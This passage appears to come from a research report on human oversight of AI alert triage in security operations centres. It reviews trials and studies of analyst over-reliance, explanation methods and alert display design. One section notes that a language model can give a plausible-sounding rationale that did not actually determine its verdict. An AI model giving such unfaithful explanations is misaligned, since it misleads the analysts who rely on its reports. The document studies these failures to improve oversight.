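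Order could have affected the main result too. The last 20 emails in the Aware group's queue were always 19 harmless ones and the attack labelled harmless. Analysts may have missed the attack partly because they were tired or had stopped expecting attacks. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the labels, so its miss rate for these attacks would separate the effect of order from the effect of the labels, but the paper does not report it.

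Planted errors also differ from real ones. Bono made them from attacks the agent had recognised, but the attacks an agent really misses are probably harder to spot, for people as well as for the agent. The analysts might catch fewer than 54% of those, which would strengthen the case for closing these emails unread. On the other hand, a real explanation might contain a mistake that reveals the agent's error, whereas Bono made sure that no detail in the planted explanations obviously contradicted the email.

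The accuracy figures the Aware group received, such as "95% of harmless verdicts are correct", may have reassured them and encouraged them to agree with the agent. The same agent misses one attack in five. Its harmless verdicts are usually correct because most emails are harmless, and labelling every email in this queue harmless would be right 80% of the time. Analysts might have looked more carefully if Bono had told them about the missed attacks instead.

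Microsoft ran this trial on its own product. The random assignment and published tables make it much stronger evidence than the vendor surveys, and Microsoft had no commercial reason to invent the finding about wrong "harmless" labels. But the headline figures rest on the most favourable assumptions, and nobody outside Microsoft appears to have repeated the trial.

### When deferring is rational

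An analyst can accept a wrong verdict without being biased. If a system is usually right, following it can be the best policy even though it sometimes leads to mistakes she could have avoided.

By the trial's scoring, the Aware analysts deferred too little to the agent. An analyst who copied all 25 of its verdicts without reading any emails would have scored 35 of the 40 available points. Judging by their error rates, the Aware group averaged about 33 and the Control group about 29. Copying would also have taken almost no time, and speed counted towards the payment.

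The formula for the best response criterion (β) leads to the same conclusion. If a "harmless" label is right 95% of the time, the emails with that label include 19 harmless ones for every attack. Since recognising an attack earned four times as many points, the best β is 19 × ¼, or 4.75. An analyst should therefore overrule the label only if what she sees is at least 4.75 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless email.

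The error rates imply that β for these emails was about 1.8 in the Aware group and 0.7 in the Control group. Sensitivity (d′) differed much less, at roughly 1.2 in the Aware group and 1.3 in the Control group. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages, with one planted attack per person. They suggest that the label mostly made analysts more reluctant to call an email malicious and barely weakened their ability to recognise an attack.

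Whether the analysts were too reluctant depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. A β of 1.8 would be right if a missed attack were about 11 times as bad (19 ÷ 1.8). If it is only four times as bad, as in the scoring, the analysts should have trusted the label more. If a needless check costs $20 and a missed attack costs $50,000, as in the earlier figures, they should have trusted the label far less and investigated on the slightest suspicion.

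So the 46% is clear evidence of over-reliance in individual cases, because the Control group shows that most analysts could have recognised these attacks. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the analysts may still have looked for evidence themselves. The Aware group spent less time on harmless emails (1.8 minutes compared with 2.4), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper doesn't give the time for the planted attack alone.

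Researchers could recognise bias more easily if they changed the stakes, for example by deducting 40 points for a missed attack instead of four. Analysts who were deferring rationally would then check "harmless" labels more carefully, while those acting out of habit would carry on as before.

Experiments outside SOCs suggest that people are often poor at judging how much to rely on a system. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compared people who had an automated aid with statistical models of how best to combine two opinions, and replicated earlier findings that people with an aid often do worse than these models. They can do worse by following the aid too little as well as too much. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with the help of an accurate model.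 They scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model alone scored 0.90.

It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from showing a single verdict, because no group in Microsoft's trial saw alternatives. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's two leading answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Compared with a baseline without this help, people were much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. A second option is apparently not enough if both come from the same mistaken system. This difference between the two sets of questions did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

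### Do people and AI do better together?

Microsoft's result fits a pattern across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

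People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as analysts do when they decide whether an email is malicious. For tasks such as writing text or creating images, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant.

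When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same system design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

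If that is correct, analysts should be most useful on alerts where they know something the system doesn't, such as when the company updated its backup software, and least useful where they have the same evidence as the system and it is clearly better. The analysts in Microsoft's trial had never worked at the organisation and saw only a folder of files, so the trial may underestimate what a SOC's own staff would add.

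Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and process 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain the overall pattern because it matches the earlier, conventional review.

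These averages don't show that a SOC should remove its analysts. Results varied widely between experiments, and an average may hide the rare, damaging mistakes that matter most in security. A SOC also doesn't always know whether its analysts or the system perform better, particularly when attackers change their methods.

Assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance may help. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though other features of those experiments may explain this. Microsoft divides the work by letting its agent close cases that no person reads, which makes the agent solely responsible for the decisions in which a mistake is hardest to discover.

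### Evidence from other security tools

An earlier Microsoft trial gave 149 novices a language-model assistant. Ndichu and colleagues report that the novices worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but note that Microsoft was again testing its own product, that participants knew whether they had the assistant, and that nobody has independently replicated the result. An average improvement also can't show what people do when the assistant is wrong.

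*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) provides some evidence from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted reports on alerts for the analysts. The companion and the analysts agreed on 72 verdicts and disagreed outright on seven. In all seven, the companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the companion. It reported that a particular piece of malware was on a computer that had contacted a legitimate service for looking up internet addresses, although nothing connected that contact to the malware.

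The paper presents the analyst's correction as a sign that staff did not trust the companion blindly. That is fair for this case, but the correction involved the type of wrong verdict that Microsoft's analysts also seemed to resist. No analyst overturned a "benign" draft. Either the companion never wrongly drafted one or the analysts failed to notice, and the count of agreements doesn't show which. To find out, the SOC would have to reinvestigate a sample of the 72 without showing the reviewers the earlier verdicts.

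### Language models can defer too

A language model that triages alerts may also accept another tool's report too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations look for vulnerabilities in code and gave them notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were falsified. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false alarm that the check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to search for the check and find it. Microsoft's analysts showed a similar asymmetry, although the causes may differ. Changing the models' instructions did not reliably help, but verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's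 gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Tsegai and colleagues likewise found that a triage agent could introduce new errors if it reviewed a decision in the same context where it had made it. An analyst who accepts such a system's "harmless" verdict may therefore be relying on a tool's report that neither she nor the language model has checked.

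## Do explanations help operators catch a detector's mistakes?

The agent in Microsoft's phishing trial explained every verdict in a short paragraph, and analysts still accepted nearly half of its wrong "harmless" labels. Other kinds of explanation might help analysts catch more of these mistakes, especially if they give them something to check.

### Five explanations of one score

**Feature contributions** divide the svc-backup score of 0.87 among the facts the classifier used. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method, starts from a base value and adds or subtracts an amount for each fact to reach the model's score. In this invented breakdown, the base value is the score of an ordinary script launch.

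| Feature | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.04 |
| Script is encoded | +0.46 | 0.50 |
| Script is new to this account | +0.28 | 0.78 |
| Machine is a file server | +0.12 | 0.90 |
| Time is 02:13 | +0.05 | 0.95 |
| Backup software started the script | −0.08 | 0.87 |

SHAP calculates each amount by averaging over the different orders in which the facts could be added. Suppose encoding raises the score by 0.30 if the script is familiar and by 0.62 if it is new. The average is 0.46. Being new raises the score by 0.12 for a plain script and by 0.44 for an encoded one, which averages 0.28. (This assumes that the other three facts always count the same.)

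The table shows the analyst that the encoding contributed most to the classifier's score, so decoding the script is a sensible next step. The encoding alone would add only 0.30 and the script's newness only 0.12. The other 0.32 arises because the script is both encoded and new, but SHAP splits it equally between the two facts, so the analyst can't see that the combination mattered. She also can't see from the table that the company updated its backup software on Monday, because the classifier had no data about that.

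Another common method, LIME, makes small changes to an event and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates eight methods, including SHAP and LIME, with one log entry about a failed login. All eight highlight the username "admin", and seven highlight the address the attempt came from. An analyst could have read both in the log entry. The address begins with 192.168, a range for internal networks, so she would next want to know whose machine it is, but none of the eight explanations includes that information.

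**A counterfactual** describes a change that would have produced a different result: "If svc-backup had run this script before, the score would have been 0.43 and there would have been no alert." (Subtracting the contribution of 0.28 from 0.87 would give 0.59, but the score falls further because the effect of the combination disappears too.) This gives the analyst a specific question to investigate, which is why Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs. But the score would also have fallen, to 0.25, if the script had not been encoded. The software selects which change to show, and may direct her attention to the wrong one.

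An explanation based on **similar past cases** might show the operator three earlier alerts, two that analysts closed after tracing them to a software update and one caused by an attack. These cases can suggest an innocent cause that the classifier has no data on. But the explanation doesn't show how the software measures similarity, and if an analyst wrongly closed one of the earlier alerts, the explanation will include that mistake.

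**A highlighted event graph** marks the most influential lines in a graph of programs, files and network addresses, like the ones NoDoze builds to rank alerts. For svc-backup, it might highlight the lines from the backup software to the script and from the script to an unfamiliar address. This shows the analyst a sequence that a list of features would break up. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds such graphs to a detector that raises an alert when events are hard to predict from earlier ones. In its example, a web server starts a command program, which reads a password file and connects to an outside address.

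The choice of lines in an explanation graph can be partly arbitrary. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that standard methods could highlight different events after a slight change in their starting conditions, especially when several paths could account for the same anomaly. Their own method reduces the problem by averaging over many possible explanations, but its reports do not yet show how uncertain each line is, so an analyst who sees one graph cannot tell that a second run might have produced a different one.

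**A written rationale** gives the reasons in sentences: "A script that this account has never run before started at night on a file server. Its text is encoded, as attackers' scripts often are, so the activity is probably malicious." The analyst can read this in a few seconds. However, it presents the hour as prominently as the encoding, even though the hour added only 0.05 to the score, and it leaves out the one fact that lowered the score.

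### Faithful, popular or useful

Researchers evaluate explanations in three ways, and a good result in one is no guarantee of a good result in another.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computes. A SOC can test this by changing a fact the explanation cites and scoring the event again. For example, if an explanation gives the hour as the main reason for an alert, the SOC can change the time from 02:13 to 14:13. If the score falls to 0.82 and that still raises an alert, the hour was not the main reason.

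An explanation can be faithful to the classifier even when the classifier's verdict is wrong. Every number in the SHAP table could be correct even though the flagged script is part of the new backup software. Unfaithful explanations can also help the analyst. For example, a language model with access to maintenance records might mention Monday's update, even though the classifier did not use that information.

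A SOC mostly needs to know whether operators who see an explanation accept more of the detector's right verdicts and reject more of its wrong ones. Testing this requires some wrong verdicts, a comparison group that sees the verdicts without explanations, and separate results for right and wrong verdicts. Researchers can also ask operators whether they like an explanation or find it trustworthy, but that matters less to a SOC.

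Dhanuka and Rastogi tested the faithfulness of their system's explanations on a recorded attack and report that the highlighted events preserved the model's decisions well. Their paper's subtitle refers to enhancing analysts' trust, but they have not finished the display that analysts would use.

To learn what analysts want, Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts across four continents. Participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. This fits what practitioners wanted in earlier interviews, but if a good explanation makes analysts tolerate a less accurate detector, it may also make them accept more of its mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that junior analysts could blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation they do not fully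 understand, while experts might ignore one that seems too simple.

### A comparison of four explanations

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with security alerts. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Participants used a mock-up of a SOC console, where an AI made a recommendation about each alert, and classified the alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had decided the right answers beforehand.

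Each participant worked through 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation. One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave a rationale of two or three sentences, and a third gave a counterfactual, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and let participants open a rationale underneath.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
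|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload out of 100, self-rated | 38 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| "Trust calibration" out of 100 | 54 | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

With 96 decisions per display, 65% is about 62 correct and 82% is about 79. The hybrid was significantly better than confidence or a rationale alone, but not significantly better than the counterfactual, which participants found the most tiring.

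The experiment can't show that explanations are better than none, because participants always had some form of explanation and never judged alerts unaided or with only the AI's recommendation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were right or how participants did when the recommendations were wrong.

Without those figures, the higher accuracy could even conceal worse over-reliance. Suppose the AI was right about 90% of the alerts.

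| | With confidence only | With the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 65% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 65% | 20% |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 82% |

The first two rows are invented, but they produce exactly the overall accuracy that Rajhans found. In this scenario, the hybrid makes people more accurate because they agree with the AI more, but they catch far fewer of its mistakes. The opposite is equally possible, and the published results don't show which happened.

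The "trust calibration" score doesn't show whether explanations help operators catch mistakes, because it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. A higher rating is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. The share of changed decisions doesn't show it either. Rajhans calls the hybrid's changes "justified", but the definition counts every change, including a switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

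Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted rationales uncritically, but gives no separate accuracy figures for students and analysts. Surprisingly, Rajhans recommends a written rationale as the main explanation for junior staff, with a counterfactual as a second step. If novices do over-trust rationales, the reverse order would seem safer. Rajhans describes all the recommendations as preliminary because the study had few participants.

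### Less information, better decisions

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) changed how much evidence people saw. Its assistant suggests which information to look at for each alert, such as packet counts or the contents of a connection. The researchers had no records of real analysts' choices, so they trained the assistant to imitate software agents that had practised classifying recorded network traffic.

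The researchers tested ContextBuddy with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion-detection system. Participants sorted alerts into types of attack or harmless traffic, with four alerts in each of three conditions. In one condition, participants saw all the available information. In another, they saw only what ContextBuddy had selected, and in the third, they saw its selection but could switch to everything.

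| | All information | Selection only | Selection with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations (self-rated) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The selection raised the number of correct decisions from 34 to 45 out of 52, a significant gain of 21 percentage points. Participants were also about a quarter faster. They trusted the explanations slightly more when they saw everything, even though they made fewer correct decisions.

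This study tests choosing information rather than explaining a verdict. SHAP explanations appear to have been available in all three conditions. They showed evidence for and against each type of attack, and the system never recommended an answer, so it was closer to presenting alternatives than to giving a single verdict.

Evidence about mistakes is limited. Each condition included one false positive, an alert that the underlying classifier got wrong with low confidence. No participant classified it correctly with all the information, but seven of 13 did with ContextBuddy's selection. ContextBuddy alone was right on only one of the three alerts of this kind, so the seven may have been the participants who saw that one. However, ContextBuddy alone was also wrong on one of the three harmless alerts that the classifier had judged correctly, and every participant who had its help classified those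 alerts correctly.

The third condition always came last, so tiredness may partly explain why accuracy fell again. Participants also said they seemed to be consulting two versions of the assistant, which sometimes disagreed, and they lacked the expertise to decide which was right. Professional analysts might benefit more from seeing everything, and might also notice when the selection left out something important.

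### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Larger experiments outside security have tested people's decisions separately when the AI was right and when it was wrong. For one of these, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam.

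The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, to avoid a flaw in earlier research. Explanations had often improved people's accuracy in those studies, but the AI alone was nearly always more accurate still. When an AI is much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it raises their accuracy, even if they don't understand its reasons. The same could be true of the Rajhans experiment.

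Participants in the main comparison group saw the AI's answer and its calibrated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer for the reviews and gave a short argument for the logic questions.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People shown the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, even when a person had selected or written them.

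On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall averages combine these opposing effects.

On book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation did 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they received the correct answer after every question, feedback that SOC analysts rarely get.

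Participants liked the explanations more than the results justified. The most popular version used phrases chosen by a person and added counter-evidence when the AI was unsure. With this version, 70% of participants rated the AI's help on beer reviews as useful, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence, but their accuracy was no better.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

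One study used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants had to choose which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In hard mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this over-reliance. Checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size.

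The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which contained the same information but required participants to trace each step themselves. People with written directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation.

Making mistakes more obvious reduced over-reliance. In one version for hard mazes, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people relied on wrong suggestions less when they could earn 50 cents for a correct answer than when they could earn one cent. People can therefore avoid over-reliance when checking is easy or when they have enough incentive to do it.

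This helps reconcile the maze experiments with the findings of Bansal and colleagues. A highlighted phrase in a beer review doesn't prove that the review is positive, because the writer may change their mind in the last sentence. To check the AI's answer, the participant has to read the review, as she would have done without an explanation. In a hard maze, the explanation saves her most of the work of solving it.

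The effort of checking explains why explanations did not help with the beer reviews, but it doesn't fully explain why participants agreed with more wrong answers. If an explanation saves no effort, people should rely on the AI about as much as before, as they did with the written directions. The results probably differed because "left, up, right, up" contains no argument, while a passage of praise or a well-written justification gives people a reason to agree. An explanation can therefore help people check an answer, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong one.

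The cost of checking also depends on how busy the analyst is. Suppose a system labels the svc-backup alert "harmless", and one in 5,000 alerts with that label is really an attack that would cost $50,000. Accepting the label has an expected cost of $10. The analyst could investigate fully in ten minutes, or follow a link to the software maker's list of official scripts and check this script against it in 30 seconds. Assume either check would reveal an attack.

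| Value of an analyst's minute | Full investigation | 30-second check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, on a quiet night | $20 | $1 | Quick check |
| $30, with a full queue | $300 | $15 | Accept the label |

When the queue is full, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 seconds, because the analyst could spend the time on an alert that is more likely to be an attack. Analysts don't calculate this for each alert, and they seldom know how often the labels are wrong. But if they respond to effort and reward as the maze participants did, a hurried analyst will use an explanation only if she can check it almost immediately.

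The SHAP table fails that test. It shows her that the classifier reacted to the encoding, but she still has to decode the script and find out who launched it. A link to the official script would pass, provided the two scripts are compared exactly. A link to the record of Monday's update would be just as quick to check but much less safe, because it would make every encoded script from svc-backup look legitimate, including one from an intruder who has stolen the account's password.

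Explanations also take time to read, so they add to an analyst's work unless they replace some of it. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* and describe this added work as "explanation load". The interviewees shifted their attention from the original events to the machine's confidence scores and reasons, which they then had to verify. *Beyond the Black Box*, which models such decisions mathematically, notes that research often overlooks how explanations affect people's effort and fatigue.

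A maze solution is easier to check than a security alert. All the evidence is on the screen, a path through a wall is certainly wrong, and the participants needed no specialist knowledge. An analyst's evidence is spread across several logs, and even a genuine update doesn't rule out a break-in on the same night. The experiments make it plausible that evidence analysts can check quickly would help in a SOC, but nobody has shown how large the effect would be.

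### Arguing against the verdict

If an explanation persuades people to agree with an AI, software could instead show them reasons to disagree. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting evidence for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one. This method also doesn't flag mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

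Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted the explanation to the person. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

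Srinivasan and Thomason then gave people reasons against the AI's answer when their trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20% across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

A SOC would struggle to copy the method exactly. Participants rated their trust after every case, and the researchers could not reliably predict those ratings from behaviour alone. Analysts also don't usually learn the right answer within seconds, so their trust may change for reasons largely unrelated to the system's accuracy. A simpler version would always show the strongest evidence against a "harmless" label, because wrongly accepting that label does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, but analysts might learn to ignore the evidence if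 it appeared on every alert.

### Rationales from language models

Language models make it practical to attach a written rationale to every alert. A model can translate a SHAP table into plain language or explain its own verdict, and these two kinds of explanation can fail in different ways.

Software or a reviewer can check a rationale translated from a SHAP table against the table itself, and can detect, for example, that the rationale presents the hour as the main reason when the table gives it a contribution of 0.05. The translation may still add background that the detector did not use. Ndichu and colleagues describe PAIEL, a system by Kaneko and others that gives a language model extra information about network protocols. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and easier to act on than those of the basic model. These judgments don't show whether analysts caught more of the detector's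 mistakes.

When a language model explains its own verdict, operators have no table to compare. The model can give a plausible reason that didn't determine its answer, and asking for a fuller explanation may only produce more text. The SOC can test the reason by changing the evidence it cites and running the alert again. It would need to repeat the test several times, because the answer may vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

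An explanation may accurately report why the model reached its verdict and still be wrong about the network. For example, the model might call an alert harmless because "this is the nightly backup", but an intruder could still have launched the script. The analyst therefore has to check whether the stated facts are true and whether they justify the verdict, and can't judge either from how well the explanation is written.

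In the Rajhans experiment, participants decided fastest when given written rationales, taking 16.7 seconds on average. That speed is an advantage if the reasons are right. If the verdict is wrong, the cost-of-checking account predicts that operators will have trouble catching the mistake, because a rationale that is quick to read may be slow to verify.

A rationale would be easier to check if each claim linked to the log entry or record behind it. The analyst could then see whether svc-backup had run the script before. But a link only shows that a source exists, so someone still has to read the entry and notice if the claim doesn't match it.

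### Should researchers stop explaining black boxes?

Some researchers think these difficulties are fundamental. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise explanations that developers add to an opaque model afterwards to win users' trust. They argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, people could use it in place of the model, which would no longer be a black box. An explanation that omits or changes anything is not completely faithful, and users may be unable to tell where it departs from the model.

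Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems. Most of the systems offered shallow explanations with little or no interaction, although the interactive ones contributed most to users' understanding. Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to focus on verification rather than explanation, with qualified experts testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They do not object to models that people can understand directly, and they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

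A partial explanation can still be accurate about the part that matters, which weakens the dilemma. If the SHAP table correctly identifies encoding as the largest influence, the analyst can use that fact without knowing every calculation behind the 0.87. But she can't tell from the table alone whether it is accurate, so the SOC has to test a method's faithfulness before relying on it.

Verification also can't replace explanations completely. It might show that 2% of a system's "harmless" labels are wrong, which would help a manager decide whether to use the system, but an analyst looking at the svc-backup alert still wouldn't know whether its label is one of the 2%. In a SOC, the real outcome is also often unknown, because nobody reinvestigates most closed alerts.

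A stronger reply, supported by the maze experiments, is that explanations can help by giving people evidence about the problem, even if they reveal nothing about the model. People caught a simulated AI's wrong answers by comparing its highlighted paths with the maze, although the paths revealed nothing about how a real model works. An analyst could likewise use an exact match with the software maker's script to judge the svc-backup alert, even if the classifier had reached its score for different reasons.

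## How should an alert and its explanation be displayed?

A link to the software maker's official script might help an analyst more than a breakdown of the detector's score, but only if she sees the link when she opens the alert. A single-verdict card for the svc-backup example could look like this.

| Suspicious script | |
|---|---|
| Account | svc-backup |
| Label | Malicious |
| Score | 0.87 |

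The operator can agree or disagree with this card, but it gives her nothing to check, and she could easily mistake its uncalibrated score for an 87% chance of an attack.

### The redesigned alert

The next card covers the same alert, with equally invented details.

| Row | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| What happened | 02:13: svc-backup started an encoded script on the file server. 02:16: the server contacted an address it had never contacted before. |
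| What is normal | The account backs up 40 servers every night. It had never used an encoded script before tonight. |
| Points to an attack | None of the other 39 servers contacted the unfamiliar address. |
| Points to a software update | The backup software started the script. An administrator updated that software on Monday. The other 39 servers also ran encoded scripts tonight. |
| Uncertainty | Of last month's 100 alerts with similar scores, 2 were attacks. The score ignores the connection and the update. |
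| Not known | Who owns the address, and whether the script is the software maker's own. |
| Searched | Server and firewall logs, 01:43 to 02:43. |
| Next check | Compare the script with the maker's official copy (30 seconds). If it differs, escalate. If it matches, look up the address before closing. |

The label and the 0.87 are missing on purpose. The analyst can open them after she has recorded a first judgement.

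The first row combines events from two logs because an analyst who opens only the server's log never learns of the connection. The second row is included because analysts rarely look up an alert's history. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts searched only once for how often an alert had fired before. Otherwise they relied on memory, which is little help on the first night after an update.

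The two rows of evidence let the analyst consider both explanations, and the uncertainty row replaces the raw score with a count. The count also shows how little data is behind it, since two attacks in 100 alerts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The display does not list encoding as a sign of an attack because encoding already raised the score, and listing it would encourage the analyst to count it twice.

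Without the "Searched" row, she could mistake a gap in the search for a lack of activity. An analyst made this mistake in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025). The tool automatically searched the 30 minutes before and after an alert, and the analyst dismissed a real attack because nothing relevant happened in the 30 minutes after the alert.

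The last row suggests a quick check that gives different results for an update and an attack. Together, the rows are meant to make the alert explainable, analytical and contextual, three of the qualities that Alahmadi and colleagues want. Filling in the rows requires data that many SOCs have not connected to their consoles, such as maintenance records and an up-to-date inventory of machines.

### Weighing several explanations

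The two rows of evidence follow an approach that Miller (2023) calls evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The system gives people evidence for and against several hypotheses and lets them decide which one fits best, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it.

To weigh the svc-backup evidence, the analyst starts with two attacks for every 98 harmless alerts. If half of all intruders' scripts but only 1% of harmless backup scripts contact a new address within minutes, such a connection is 50 times as likely in an attack and raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 50%. If 90% of harmless scripts but only 1% of intruders' scripts match the maker's official copy, a match would then lower the probability to about 1%. Even a 1% probability justifies looking up the address at the costs assumed earlier, $20 for a check and $50,000 for a missed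 attack.

This calculation works only if the connection and the match are independent within each explanation. A SOC will also seldom know the percentages, so a card showing "50%" would look more exact than it is. Describing the evidence in words avoids this, but the analyst must then judge how much each piece counts.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on a task about house prices. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, and slightly more often failed to follow it when they should have.

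In security, Singh and colleagues designed ContextBuddy around evaluative AI. They showed participants typical past values for each feature, so that participants could compare the AI's evidence with information the AI had not produced. But no condition included a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether evaluative AI works better than recommendations.

A list of hypotheses can also mislead if the right one is missing. For example, the card might list only an attack and Monday's update when the cause was an administrator testing a new backup tool. The card should therefore let the analyst add her own explanation.

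### Showing what the machine did and expects

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to automated systems. In its model, an operator should be able to see the system's current actions and goals, the reasons for those actions, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is.

For a system that investigates the svc-backup alert, the first level would be "searching the firewall log for connections from this server". The second would be "because an intruder's script would probably contact an outside machine". The third would be "if this is an attack, the intruder can reach 39 more servers, but half of the relevant logs have not arrived yet". The redesigned card covers the third level less well than the first two because it has no row for what an intruder could do next. A SOC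 could add that row to alerts about accounts with wide access.

The model is about understanding the machine rather than the situation, which Endsley's original levels address. An analyst could know exactly why a system searched the firewall log and still not know who owns the address.

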